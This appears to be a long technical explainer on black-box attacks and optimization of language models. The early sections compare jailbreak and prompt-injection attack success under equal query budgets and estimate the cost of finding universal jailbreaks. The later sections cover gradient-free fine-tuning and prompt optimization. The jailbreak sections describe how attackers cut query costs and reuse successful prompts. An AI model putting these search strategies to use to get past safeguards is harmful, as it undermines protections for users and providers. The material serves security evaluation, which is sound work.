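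Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap at 100 attempts suggests that, as with repeated sampling, some cases are much harder than others.

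The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

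In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

OpenAI reports GPT-5.6 differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% per attack for hidden instructions against GPT-5.6 Sol. The average alone is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 44% of the time. If attacks always worked in the same few cases and never in the rest, the success rate would still be 3.77% after 15 attempts.

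### Eleven attacks with equal budgets

Most papers on jailbreaks give each attack its own number of attempts, so a higher success rate may only reflect more attempts. He et al. therefore gave every attack up to 100 replies from the target model for each of 200 harmful requests. Refusals and blocked replies counted toward the 100, and the attack stopped at its first success. The main comparison covered five models: two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. The table shows five of the attacks.

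| Attack | Average success over five models | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by an attacker model (ReNeLLM) | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Eight fixed templates (CodeAttack) | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Repeated random sampling | 81.3% | 54.5% |
| Guided search with branching (TAP) | 70.3% | 85.0% |
| Guided search with one prompt at a time (PAIR) | 60.8% | 78.5% |

The other six averaged between 24.1% and 88.5%. Rankings changed with the budget. On the smaller Llama model, TAP led repeated sampling 60.5% to 43.5% after five replies but trailed it 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. A researcher could therefore report either attack as the stronger one by choosing where to stop.

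Repeated sampling stayed competitive because it kept improving with extra replies, while several of the more complex attacks did badly on some targets. On the two gpt-oss models, it succeeded 92.0% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% and 22.5% for TAP. He and colleagues suggest that these models refuse in such uniform language that another attack, which picks its next strategy from the replies, could learn little from them. The attacker models also had only about seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same replies.

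The result depends heavily on the target. On GPT-4o, TAP and PAIR both did much better than repeated sampling. In a second test with only 20 replies per request, repeated sampling succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43%. That test used other requests and a different judge, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the first set. Still, random changes alone look like a poor choice against newer models when queries are scarce.

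Counting only the target's replies also understates the cost of some attacks. ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 replies in the main test, but it can call its attacker model several times before each query to the target. In the 20-reply test, it averaged about 19 attacker calls per request, and TAP averaged about 50. He et al. built an attack from cheap components that averaged 81% success over five models with seven attacker calls per request, though only 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

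He et al. acknowledge that they did not test multi-turn attacks and that their budget leaves out token use, API prices and the work of writing templates by hand. Two attacks with equal budgets can therefore cost very different amounts. The omissions favor fixed templates most, because most of the effort goes into writing them beforehand.

### One harmful reply or a reusable attack

A prompt that works once may not work again. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent successful prompts, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. This may not matter to someone who needs one answer, but such a prompt is not much use for the next request.

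Hayase and colleagues attacked OpenAI's moderation service both with a separate search for each text and with a single reusable suffix. The separate searches got 91.4% of the texts past the classifier with ten API requests per text. Finding a suffix that worked on nearly all new texts took 2,000 requests, but that is fewer than four for each of the 554 new texts. A reusable attack therefore takes fewer requests overall if the attacker has enough texts to use it on.

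Attackers can also save queries by reusing part of what they learn. The attack in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) favours prompts that have already worked on other harmful requests, and it needed up to 94% fewer queries than earlier methods. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks*, added a memory of successful prompts and strategies to a guided search, which cut the average number of queries by a factor of up to 7.9. Both figures are best cases against particular baselines.

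Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, priced reusable attacks directly. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their estimate is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

Proving that an attack is reliable is the expensive part, because it takes about 100 attempts to distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. An attacker can save money by first trying each candidate attack on a handful of requests and dropping the weak candidates. For Grok 4.5, this reduced the estimated cost from $719–$954 to $102–$206, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal attack on any model.

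The much-quoted $58 for Grok 4.5 is a different measure, the total spent divided by the number of attacks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for cyberattacks on the same basis. The estimate for an attacker who stops at the first reliable attack is $206, which is closer to what one attacker would pay because it allows for near-duplicates among the 63 attacks. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to attack by either measure.

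The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of a successful search. If none of n candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would work, so a search should have to try at least n/3 candidates on average. A lucky attacker could still succeed earlier. The figure is the same for every model and field in which the search found nothing, so it reflects the size of the test and doesn't show that these models are equally secure.

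The bound also applies only to this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Those attacks come closest to replacing a gradient. Their automated judge was also conservative. In a check on Gemini 3.1 Pro and three earlier models, the judge missed 23.6% of the replies that human reviewers identified as harmful and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

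### The cost of developing the method

These dollar figures exclude the work of inventing the attack, which can cost far more than running it. UK AISI spent months developing its search, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Six weeks of a $200,000 annual salary is about $23,000, roughly 70 times the larger of the two query bills.

Skilled labor is expensive in other attacks too. Cunningham and colleagues report 1,700 hours of human testing, which would have cost $85,000 at $50 an hour.

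Expertise can also make the search much shorter. In Timm and colleagues' tests, 77% of 500 expert-chosen combinations were universal attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of random ones. The share rose from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and stayed at zero on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Once someone publishes a method, later attackers can skip much of this work. UK AISI withheld its code and some details of its algorithm for that reason. Timm and colleagues combined techniques that mostly came from public papers, code repositories and forums. They usually had to adapt these techniques because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely.

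## Can a model be fine-tuned with forward passes alone?

All the attacks so far search for an input and leave the model unchanged. The two-query gradient estimate described earlier works for any list of numbers, including the weights that fine-tuning adjusts. It needs only two loss values, each from one forward pass.

Since 2023, researchers have fine-tuned models with 13 billion weights using forward passes alone, in between a few hundred and 20,000 steps. The method had long looked useless for large models because the worst-case factor d equals the number of weights.

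### Two forward passes per step

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, introduced MeZO, a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a batch of training examples and a random seed.
2. Use the seed to generate a random number z for every weight. Add εz to each weight, where ε is small, and measure the loss.
3. Generate the same random numbers again, subtract 2εz, and measure the loss on the other side.
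4. Add εz to restore the original weights.
5. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε to get the slope. Generate the random numbers once more and move every weight against the slope, in proportion to its z.

If the losses are 2.31 and 2.29 and ε is 0.001, the slope is 10. A weight whose random number was 0.5 then moves down by 5 times the learning rate.

The program saves memory by storing the seed instead of the random numbers, since the same seed always produces the same numbers. Storing the numbers would take as much space as the model. Each step also gives just one new value, the slope, so a file of less than 0.1 megabytes, holding one seed and 20,000 slopes, is enough to reconstruct the fine-tuning of a model with 66 billion weights.

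Backpropagation must store the intermediate results of the forward pass, the gradients and, with the standard optimizer Adam, running averages computed from the gradients. In Malladi and colleagues' tests, this took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, they could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights using MeZO, but one with only 2.7 billion using backpropagation with Adam.

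MeZO and ordinary fine-tuning were both tested on OPT-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 1,000 training examples per task. MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it on seven of eleven tasks. The table shows two of those seven tasks and two of the other four.

| Task | No training | Examples in the prompt | MeZO | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 58.8 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
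| SQuAD (question answering) | 46.2 | 75.9 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 46.9 | 53.1 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| CB (whether a text implies a claim) | 46.4 | 57.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |

The comparison slightly favours MeZO, because it uses the best of three MeZO versions for each task. MeZO also ran for 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 for ordinary fine-tuning. But on a 30-billion-weight model, each MeZO step was nearly eight times as fast and used an eighth of the GPUs, so MeZO used about half the GPU-hours overall. Malladi and colleagues point out that this saving depends heavily on the implementation.

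Later methods try to get more out of each forward pass by choosing better directions than purely random ones. *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang) uses curvature estimates to find the weights that seem most informative and perturbs only those. *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-tuning* (Seung, Lee and Ko) perturbs all the weights but adapts the size of the changes to the curvature, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

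### Thirty copies of a model

MeZO normally measures the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. Many tasks have no known correct answers to train on, only a way to score a finished reply. For these tasks, the usual method is reinforcement learning with backpropagation.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy instead. In each step they made 30 copies of the model, added different random noise to all the weights of each, and scored the copies' replies. They then moved the original weights by

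Δθ = (α/N) · Σ Z(i)ε(i),

where N is the number of copies, ε(i) is the noise in copy i, and α sets the step size. Z(i) is the copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so noise from better-than-average copies counts positively and noise from the others negatively. Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with only millions of weights.

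Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number using arithmetic on given numbers. The table compares the evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, for four of the seven models. The GRPO results are from the better of two settings.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
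| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples. In a second test, which rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to output a few nonsensical symbols unless the researchers penalized it for diverging from the original model. The evolution strategy never did this, even without that penalty.

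*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a smaller advantage for Qwen3-4B trained on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. After 100 steps, it was slightly ahead on three and well behind on chemistry.

The evolution strategy also used far more replies than GRPO. With 30 copies answering 200 questions in each step, 300 steps take 1.8 million replies. GRPO generated 32,000 (200 questions, eight replies to each, 20 rounds), according to the settings Hoy and colleagues list. Even the 100-step runs therefore used about 19 times as many replies as GRPO, although they avoided the computation that backpropagation requires.

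### Cheaper copies

Running many different copies of a large model is slow, mainly because a GPU has to handle a separate set of weights for each. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix out of two much smaller ones:

E = ABᵀ/√r.

For a matrix M with 4,096 rows and columns, full noise consists of 16.8 million random numbers. With r = 1, A and B have 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in total. The output for an input u is then

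u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + σ(uB)Aᵀ,

where σ sets the amount of noise. The expensive part, uMᵀ, uses the same matrix for every copy, so the GPU can process all the copies together and add the small corrections afterwards. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference, about a hundred times as fast as a standard evolution strategy with many copies. The combined update can still change a matrix in every direction, because it adds up many different E's.

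Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of open-weight recurrent models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight version reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same GPU in the same time. EGGROLL ran 1,024 replies in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO. A 14-billion-weight version, too large for GRPO on their hardware, improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL unusually well because it needs little memory per reply. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL did about as well as GRPO.

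They also trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 copies of it per step. It ended with a lower loss than a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. With only two copies per step, it did much worse. Training with few copies therefore seems to require starting from a model that already works.

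Cho and Han (2026) reduced the population further in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Training on right-or-wrong scores had seemed to need about 30 copies, but they got improvements with two after they stopped normalizing the scores. A likely reason is that normalizing two different scores always gives +1 and −1, so a lucky difference of one question counts as much as a difference of fifty. They tested capable models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and don't claim that two copies are always enough. Researchers at Cognizant, the company behind Qiu and colleagues' work, have also adapted the method to quantized models. The weights in these models can take only a limited set of values, so small updates tend to vanish.

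### How can so few copies be enough?

By the alignment formula given earlier, 30 random directions among seven billion produce an estimate almost at right angles to the true gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that for each unit of movement in the useful direction, the update moves about

√(7,000,000,000 / 30) ≈ 15,000

units in irrelevant ones. This is a best case, since noise in the scores makes the useful part smaller. Yet the reward improves.

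Their explanation is that sideways movement costs very little. If the reward near the current weights is shaped like a dome, moving sideways loses an amount proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance. In their formula, the expected loss from the sideways part of an update is

α²/(2N) × (sum of the curvatures in all directions).

As in the earlier example of effective dimension, billions of nearly flat directions can add up to very little.

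This resolves the conflict with the lower bounds. Jamieson and colleagues, for example, proved theirs for functions that curve by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which rules out flat directions. Fine-tuning a pretrained model appears to be much easier than the worst case.

#### Evidence that most directions are nearly flat

Dailey and colleagues measured how much a single update improved Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles. The improvement grew with the number of copies up to about 30 and then levelled off, even though the updates kept getting shorter. If sideways movement had still been lowering the reward substantially, reducing that movement further should have helped.

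They also found that training works even when all 30 noisy copies are worse than the original. This happened for most of the training run on Sudoku and Countdown, and in a small image classifier. With their settings, each copy lies about 84 units from the original weights, while the update moves the model only 7.6. The drop in score from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times larger for a copy than for the update. Because the space is high-dimensional, all the copies lie at almost exactly the same distance from the original, so their scores drop by similar amounts. Subtracting the average score removes this shared drop and leaves the differences that show which directions are better.

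With less noise, more copies beat the original, but the model learned more slowly. A language model's accuracy jumps up and down with tiny changes to its weights, and these jumps hid the useful differences between copies whose weights were too similar.

Hoy and colleagues found that the weights had moved 87.3 units after 100 steps and 173.0 after 400. A purely random walk with their settings would cover α√(Td/N) after T steps, which gives 87 and 173 units for the same step counts. The match is weak evidence for their conclusion that nearly all directions are flat, because the normalized scores fix the length of each step almost regardless of the rewards. The average useful movement per step can't exceed α, which adds up to at most 0.3 units over 400 steps, so the total would have been about 173 on a curved landscape too.

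The model still worked after its weights had moved so far, which is more telling. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving the weights only 1 to 2 units, in an almost perpendicular direction. When Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two resulting models in various proportions, accuracy never collapsed, as one would expect if the training objective were flat between them.

#### Evidence that few directions matter

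A related idea is that a task depends on only a small number of directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small number of parameters can work about as well as adjusting all the weights. Malladi and colleagues cite cases with fewer than 200 parameters.

MeZO provides more direct evidence. Malladi and colleagues also used it to train small sets of added weights, millions instead of billions. This took about as many steps as training all the model's weights, though it should have taken far fewer if the number of adjustable weights determined the speed. Their theory replaces d with the effective dimension r described earlier. They did not measure r because doing so for a large language model would take too much computation.

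*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song et al., 2026) proposes that the number of strongly curved directions doesn't grow in proportion to model size. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, small populations still included copies that improved the reward. The study did not measure the full range of curvatures, so this result supports the hypothesis without testing its central claim.

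#### Evidence that good solutions are common

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried a simpler method than an evolution strategy. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, each with different random noise added to its weights. They kept the 50 that did best on the training questions and, without training them further, had them vote on the answer to each new question. This mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy for the same amount of training computation. However, the other methods usually answered without a vote, and they also improved when they used one.

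The share of random changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size across models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The method failed on a small GPT-2 model and on networks without pretraining. This fits with EGGROLL, which needed huge populations to train a model from scratch.

Part of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final 86.7% accuracy came from questions that the original Qwen2.5-3B had solved but answered in the wrong format, and only 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. GRPO's gains also included many format corrections, so some of the gains reported for evolution strategies may also come from correcting the format.

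The abundance of good solutions can explain why the first steps of training are easy, but not the later steps in Dailey and colleagues' experiments, where none of the copies was better than the original. Flat directions explain those steps better. Both explanations are closely related to the idea that few directions matter. If a task constrains only 200 directions, the remaining billions are free to vary, and good solutions fill much of the space.

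### Forgetting and uninformative scores

Changes to the weights that barely affect one task can still affect the model's other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on their four tasks one after another, for 100 steps each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. With 300 steps per task, the model trained with the evolution strategy also lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports more forgetting with an evolution strategy than with GRPO, in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

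The damage was uneven. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the evolution strategy raised the model's score by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3. Qiu and colleagues had also found that their evolution strategy changed the model's replies less than GRPO did, but they trained on a single task.

Sideways movement can eventually hurt the trained task too. Liang and colleagues kept training with the same settings and saw the reward rise, peak and then decline. In their model, steep directions bring quick gains early, while random drift in gently curved directions slowly accumulates. Using more copies per step reduces the drift. GRPO runs showed a similar decline, so the problem isn't specific to evolution strategies.

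Rewards that rarely vary are a more basic obstacle. If all the copies get the same score, the step gives no information about which way to change the weights. If 30 copies each answered 200 questions and one reply in 100,000 succeeded, only about 6% of steps would include any success. Cho and Han derived a formula for how often two copies tie on right-or-wrong scores, and its predictions differed from measured rates by 0.02 on average. Ties were rare enough for training to work in models that already answered a fair share of questions correctly.

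Coarse scores can also slow learning when the model succeeds fairly often. Malladi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights, to sort questions by type. MeZO reached 94.3% when it used the probability of the correct answer and 68.6% when it used only accuracy. On sentiment classification, the difference was only 0.6 points with two classes and 4.3 with five. Sparse rewards don't always prevent these methods from working. Qiu and colleagues raised the smallest Qwen model's score on Countdown from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning barely improved it.

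### Who can change the weights?

These methods don't need gradients, but they do need access to the weights. MeZO changes every weight before each of its two forward passes, and an evolution strategy runs copies of the model that each have different weights. An ordinary inference API answers every query with the same weights, so running MeZO through it would measure the same loss twice. The estimated slope would be zero apart from any sampling noise, which more queries would only average out.

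The main effect on safety is therefore on open-weight models, which MeZO lets people fine-tune on cheaper hardware.

An API that accepted customer-supplied adapters would be an exception. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to a model's own. The common LoRA format stores two thin matrices for each large one, and EGGROLL's noise has the same form. Serving software such as vLLM can already run many adapters on one copy of a model, and the same calculation makes EGGROLL fast.

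A customer could then upload 30 random adapters, score the replies from each, combine the adapters according to their scores, and repeat. The customer would need to know the dimensions of the model's matrices but not the numbers in them. The combined update would soon become too complex for a small adapter to represent, so the customer would have to search over the adapter's own numbers instead, as some earlier researchers did. At 30 adapters per step, 300 steps would take 9,000 uploads, and the model would have to answer a batch of questions with each adapter.

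Such a service would give customers nothing they couldn't get by downloading the model if its weights are open. If the model is closed, the service would let customers change its behaviour without the provider seeing their training data, which they have to upload for hosted fine-tuning.

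## Can an optimized prompt do the work of fine-tuning?

An API user who can't change the weights can look for a prompt that has the same effect as fine-tuning and send it with every request. This works well for many narrow tasks that the model can nearly do already, but less well for skills that take long training to build.

### Searching for a prompt made of numbers

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, optimized a prompt made of embeddings instead of words. Their model, RoBERTa-large, represents each token as 1,024 numbers, so a 50-token prompt has 51,200. That is a lot for a search without gradients, so they searched over a list z of only 500 numbers:

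p = p₀ + Az

Here p₀ holds the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens, and A is a fixed random matrix that spreads each of the 500 numbers over the whole prompt. The method relies on the previous section's idea that a task depends on few directions. If it does, a random 500-dimensional slice of the prompt space probably contains a good prompt.

The search used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each round it drew 20 versions of z from a normal distribution, scored them, and moved and reshaped the distribution to favour the better ones. The budget of 8,000 API calls allowed 400 rounds. Each call scored one prompt on the entire training set, which had 16 examples per class, so a task with two classes required 256,000 predictions.

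The table shows average scores for the seven tasks, split by whether the input is one sentence or a pair. In the last column, the search started from a prompt trained on a large public dataset of sentence pairs.

| Method | Four single-sentence tasks | Three sentence-pair tasks | Sentence pairs, pre-trained starting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 71.9 | 50.0 | – |
| Prompt tuning with gradients | 75.5 | 47.5 | 73.1 |
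| Black-Box Tuning | 87.6 | 53.6 | 79.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 90.4 | 63.5 | – |

Sun and colleagues report that their method beat full fine-tuning by 83.9 to 78.9 on average when it started from a prompt pre-trained on extra data, which full fine-tuning didn't use. Without that prompt, full fine-tuning won by 78.9 to 73.0. The method's advantage over gradient-based prompt tuning is more robust, since it appears with and without the extra data. Sun and colleagues suspect that the gradient method overfitted the tiny training sets.

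Public text APIs generally can't run this method, because they don't accept embeddings as input. The search also needs the model's scores for the possible answers, which many providers no longer return. It did much worse when it used only the share of correct answers.

### Rewriting a prompt in words

A text API does accept prompts written in words, and a language model can write them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a simple prompt and build up a pool of candidates as follows:

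1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the full record of the runs, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, score it on all the validation examples and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

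In the first step, GEPA picks from the prompts that score highest on at least one validation example. The more examples a prompt leads on, the more often GEPA picks it. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1 to 6, and prompt B solves only 1 to 3 and 7. B has a lower average, but GEPA keeps it in use because it contains something that helps with example 7. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the prompt with the best average.

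The written feedback carries much more information than a score. If a system has to find several documents to answer a question, a score of zero shows only that it failed. GEPA's feedback lists the documents that are still missing, which suggests what to change in the prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, on Qwen3-8B. A rollout is one run of the system on one example and can include several model calls.

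| Task | Untrained | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private data from another model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
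| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by six percentage points on average and lost only on AIME. It also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 through OpenAI's API. The GEPA runs for all six tasks cost $86 in total.

### How strong was the reinforcement learning baseline?

The paper's best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, comes from IFBench, where GRPO used 24,000 rollouts and GEPA found its final prompt after 678. But there was no way to tell at that point that further search wouldn't improve the prompt, so the run continued to 3,593 rollouts. Counting full runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

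GRPO's training was also fairly light. It adjusted a small LoRA adapter of rank 16 instead of all the weights, for 500 steps of 48 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues report that gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If these are training steps, the weights changed only 25 times. They also tried full fine-tuning, with a similar result, but only on a simplified version of HoVer. They note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts with GRPO. A gain of one point on HotpotQA and a loss on IFBench suggest that this GRPO run was far from the best weight training can do.

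The two methods also received different information, since GRPO learned only from scores. Being able to use more than scores is an advantage of learning through text, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing prompts instead of weights.

A later paper with some of the same researchers, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite ranking. The team trained Qwen3-8B for longer with a different reinforcement learning method. They also tried alternating between weight updates and GEPA.

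| Task | Untrained | GEPA only | Reinforcement learning only | Both, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO (predicting a program's output) | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 22.9 |

Prompts alone achieved about two-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning score for CodeIO comes from step 1,100, or about 280,000 rollouts at 256 per step. That is nearly 12 times as many rollouts as GRPO had in the GEPA paper. The two papers' results are therefore consistent if prompts improve quickly and then level off, while the weights keep improving.

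Tiwari and colleagues also optimized a prompt first and then trained the weights with that prompt in place. This scored 41.5 on CodeIO and 19.3 on HoVer-hard, almost the same as reinforcement learning alone. Training had apparently built into the weights whatever the prompt supplied. Alternating between prompt optimization and weight training worked better because each new prompt suited the current weights. On a set of mathematics problems, with a different starting model, nearly all the gain came from the weights. They link this to that model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

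### When does a better prompt help?

GEPA's gains held up when Chen (2026) reran the same six tasks in *Simplicity Goes Far*, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 51.1 to 62.5. But the untrained model scored 47.3 on AIME in the rerun, well above the 38.0 it reached after GRPO training in the original paper. Differences in how researchers run a test can therefore affect scores more than the training does.

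Chen also tested whether GEPA needs its reflection and its pool of candidates. In a simpler method, a model wrote several prompts from random training examples, and Chen kept the one that did best in validation. On GPT-4.1 mini, this matched GEPA's average score with less than half as many rollouts and cost an average of $7.70 per task instead of $11.34. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on other tasks. Much of the average benefit seems to come from testing several sensible prompts.

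Other replications are mixed. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer open-weight models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, GEPA didn't help either model, unlike in the original paper, but the tasks differed. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, whereas the original system had to search for its documents. A prompt can teach a model to write better search queries, but that doesn't help when the model already has the documents.

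*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. The effect of prompt optimization also varies between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind two other models on chess puzzles and overtook both after optimization.

Noise explains some of the failures. An optimizer that tries k prompts on n validation examples keeps the one with the highest score. Even if none of them is truly better than the original, the winner will appear better by roughly

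(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between prompts on individual examples. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, GEPA compared nine prompts on 100 examples. With σ = 0.181, the formula gives 3.8 percentage points. The winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and it lost 0.8 on new questions. A similar optimizer, SkillOpt, raised a validation score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the other model, but its score on new questions fell by 3.2 points.

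*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why prompt optimization helped a small Qwen model on IFBench but not on AIME. On AIME, answers to the same question varied more between attempts than between prompts. If a model answers 30 questions once each, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/30), or about nine percentage points. An optimizer that scores prompts this way can't reliably recognize one that is three points better.

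Using more questions reduces this noise, but it can also hide real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another. Gao and colleagues therefore picked the two AIME questions on which the choice of prompt mattered most. Training on only those two produced a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests. GEPA may also miss real differences between prompts on any task where the right approach varies from question to question.

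### Paying for the prompt on every call

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns in its weights, but an optimized prompt takes up space in the context and adds to the cost of every call. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened the prompt of a model that reviews an agent's tool calls from 358 to 1,599 tokens, and two accuracy measures rose by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. At $5 per million input tokens, the extra 1,241 tokens cost about 0.6 cents per call, or $6,200 for a million calls. Discounts for repeated text can lower this cost, but the longer prompt still leaves less room for the user's own material.

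In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that existing optimizers made some prompts grow much more than that, to as much as 14.7 times their original length. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from a method that fills the prompt with worked examples.

A prompt has the advantage that a user can move it to another model, though the results vary. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimized on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), hand-written prompts beat a transferred GEPA prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, in algebra, on GLM 5. That paper's scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had only 36 questions, and small differences mean little.

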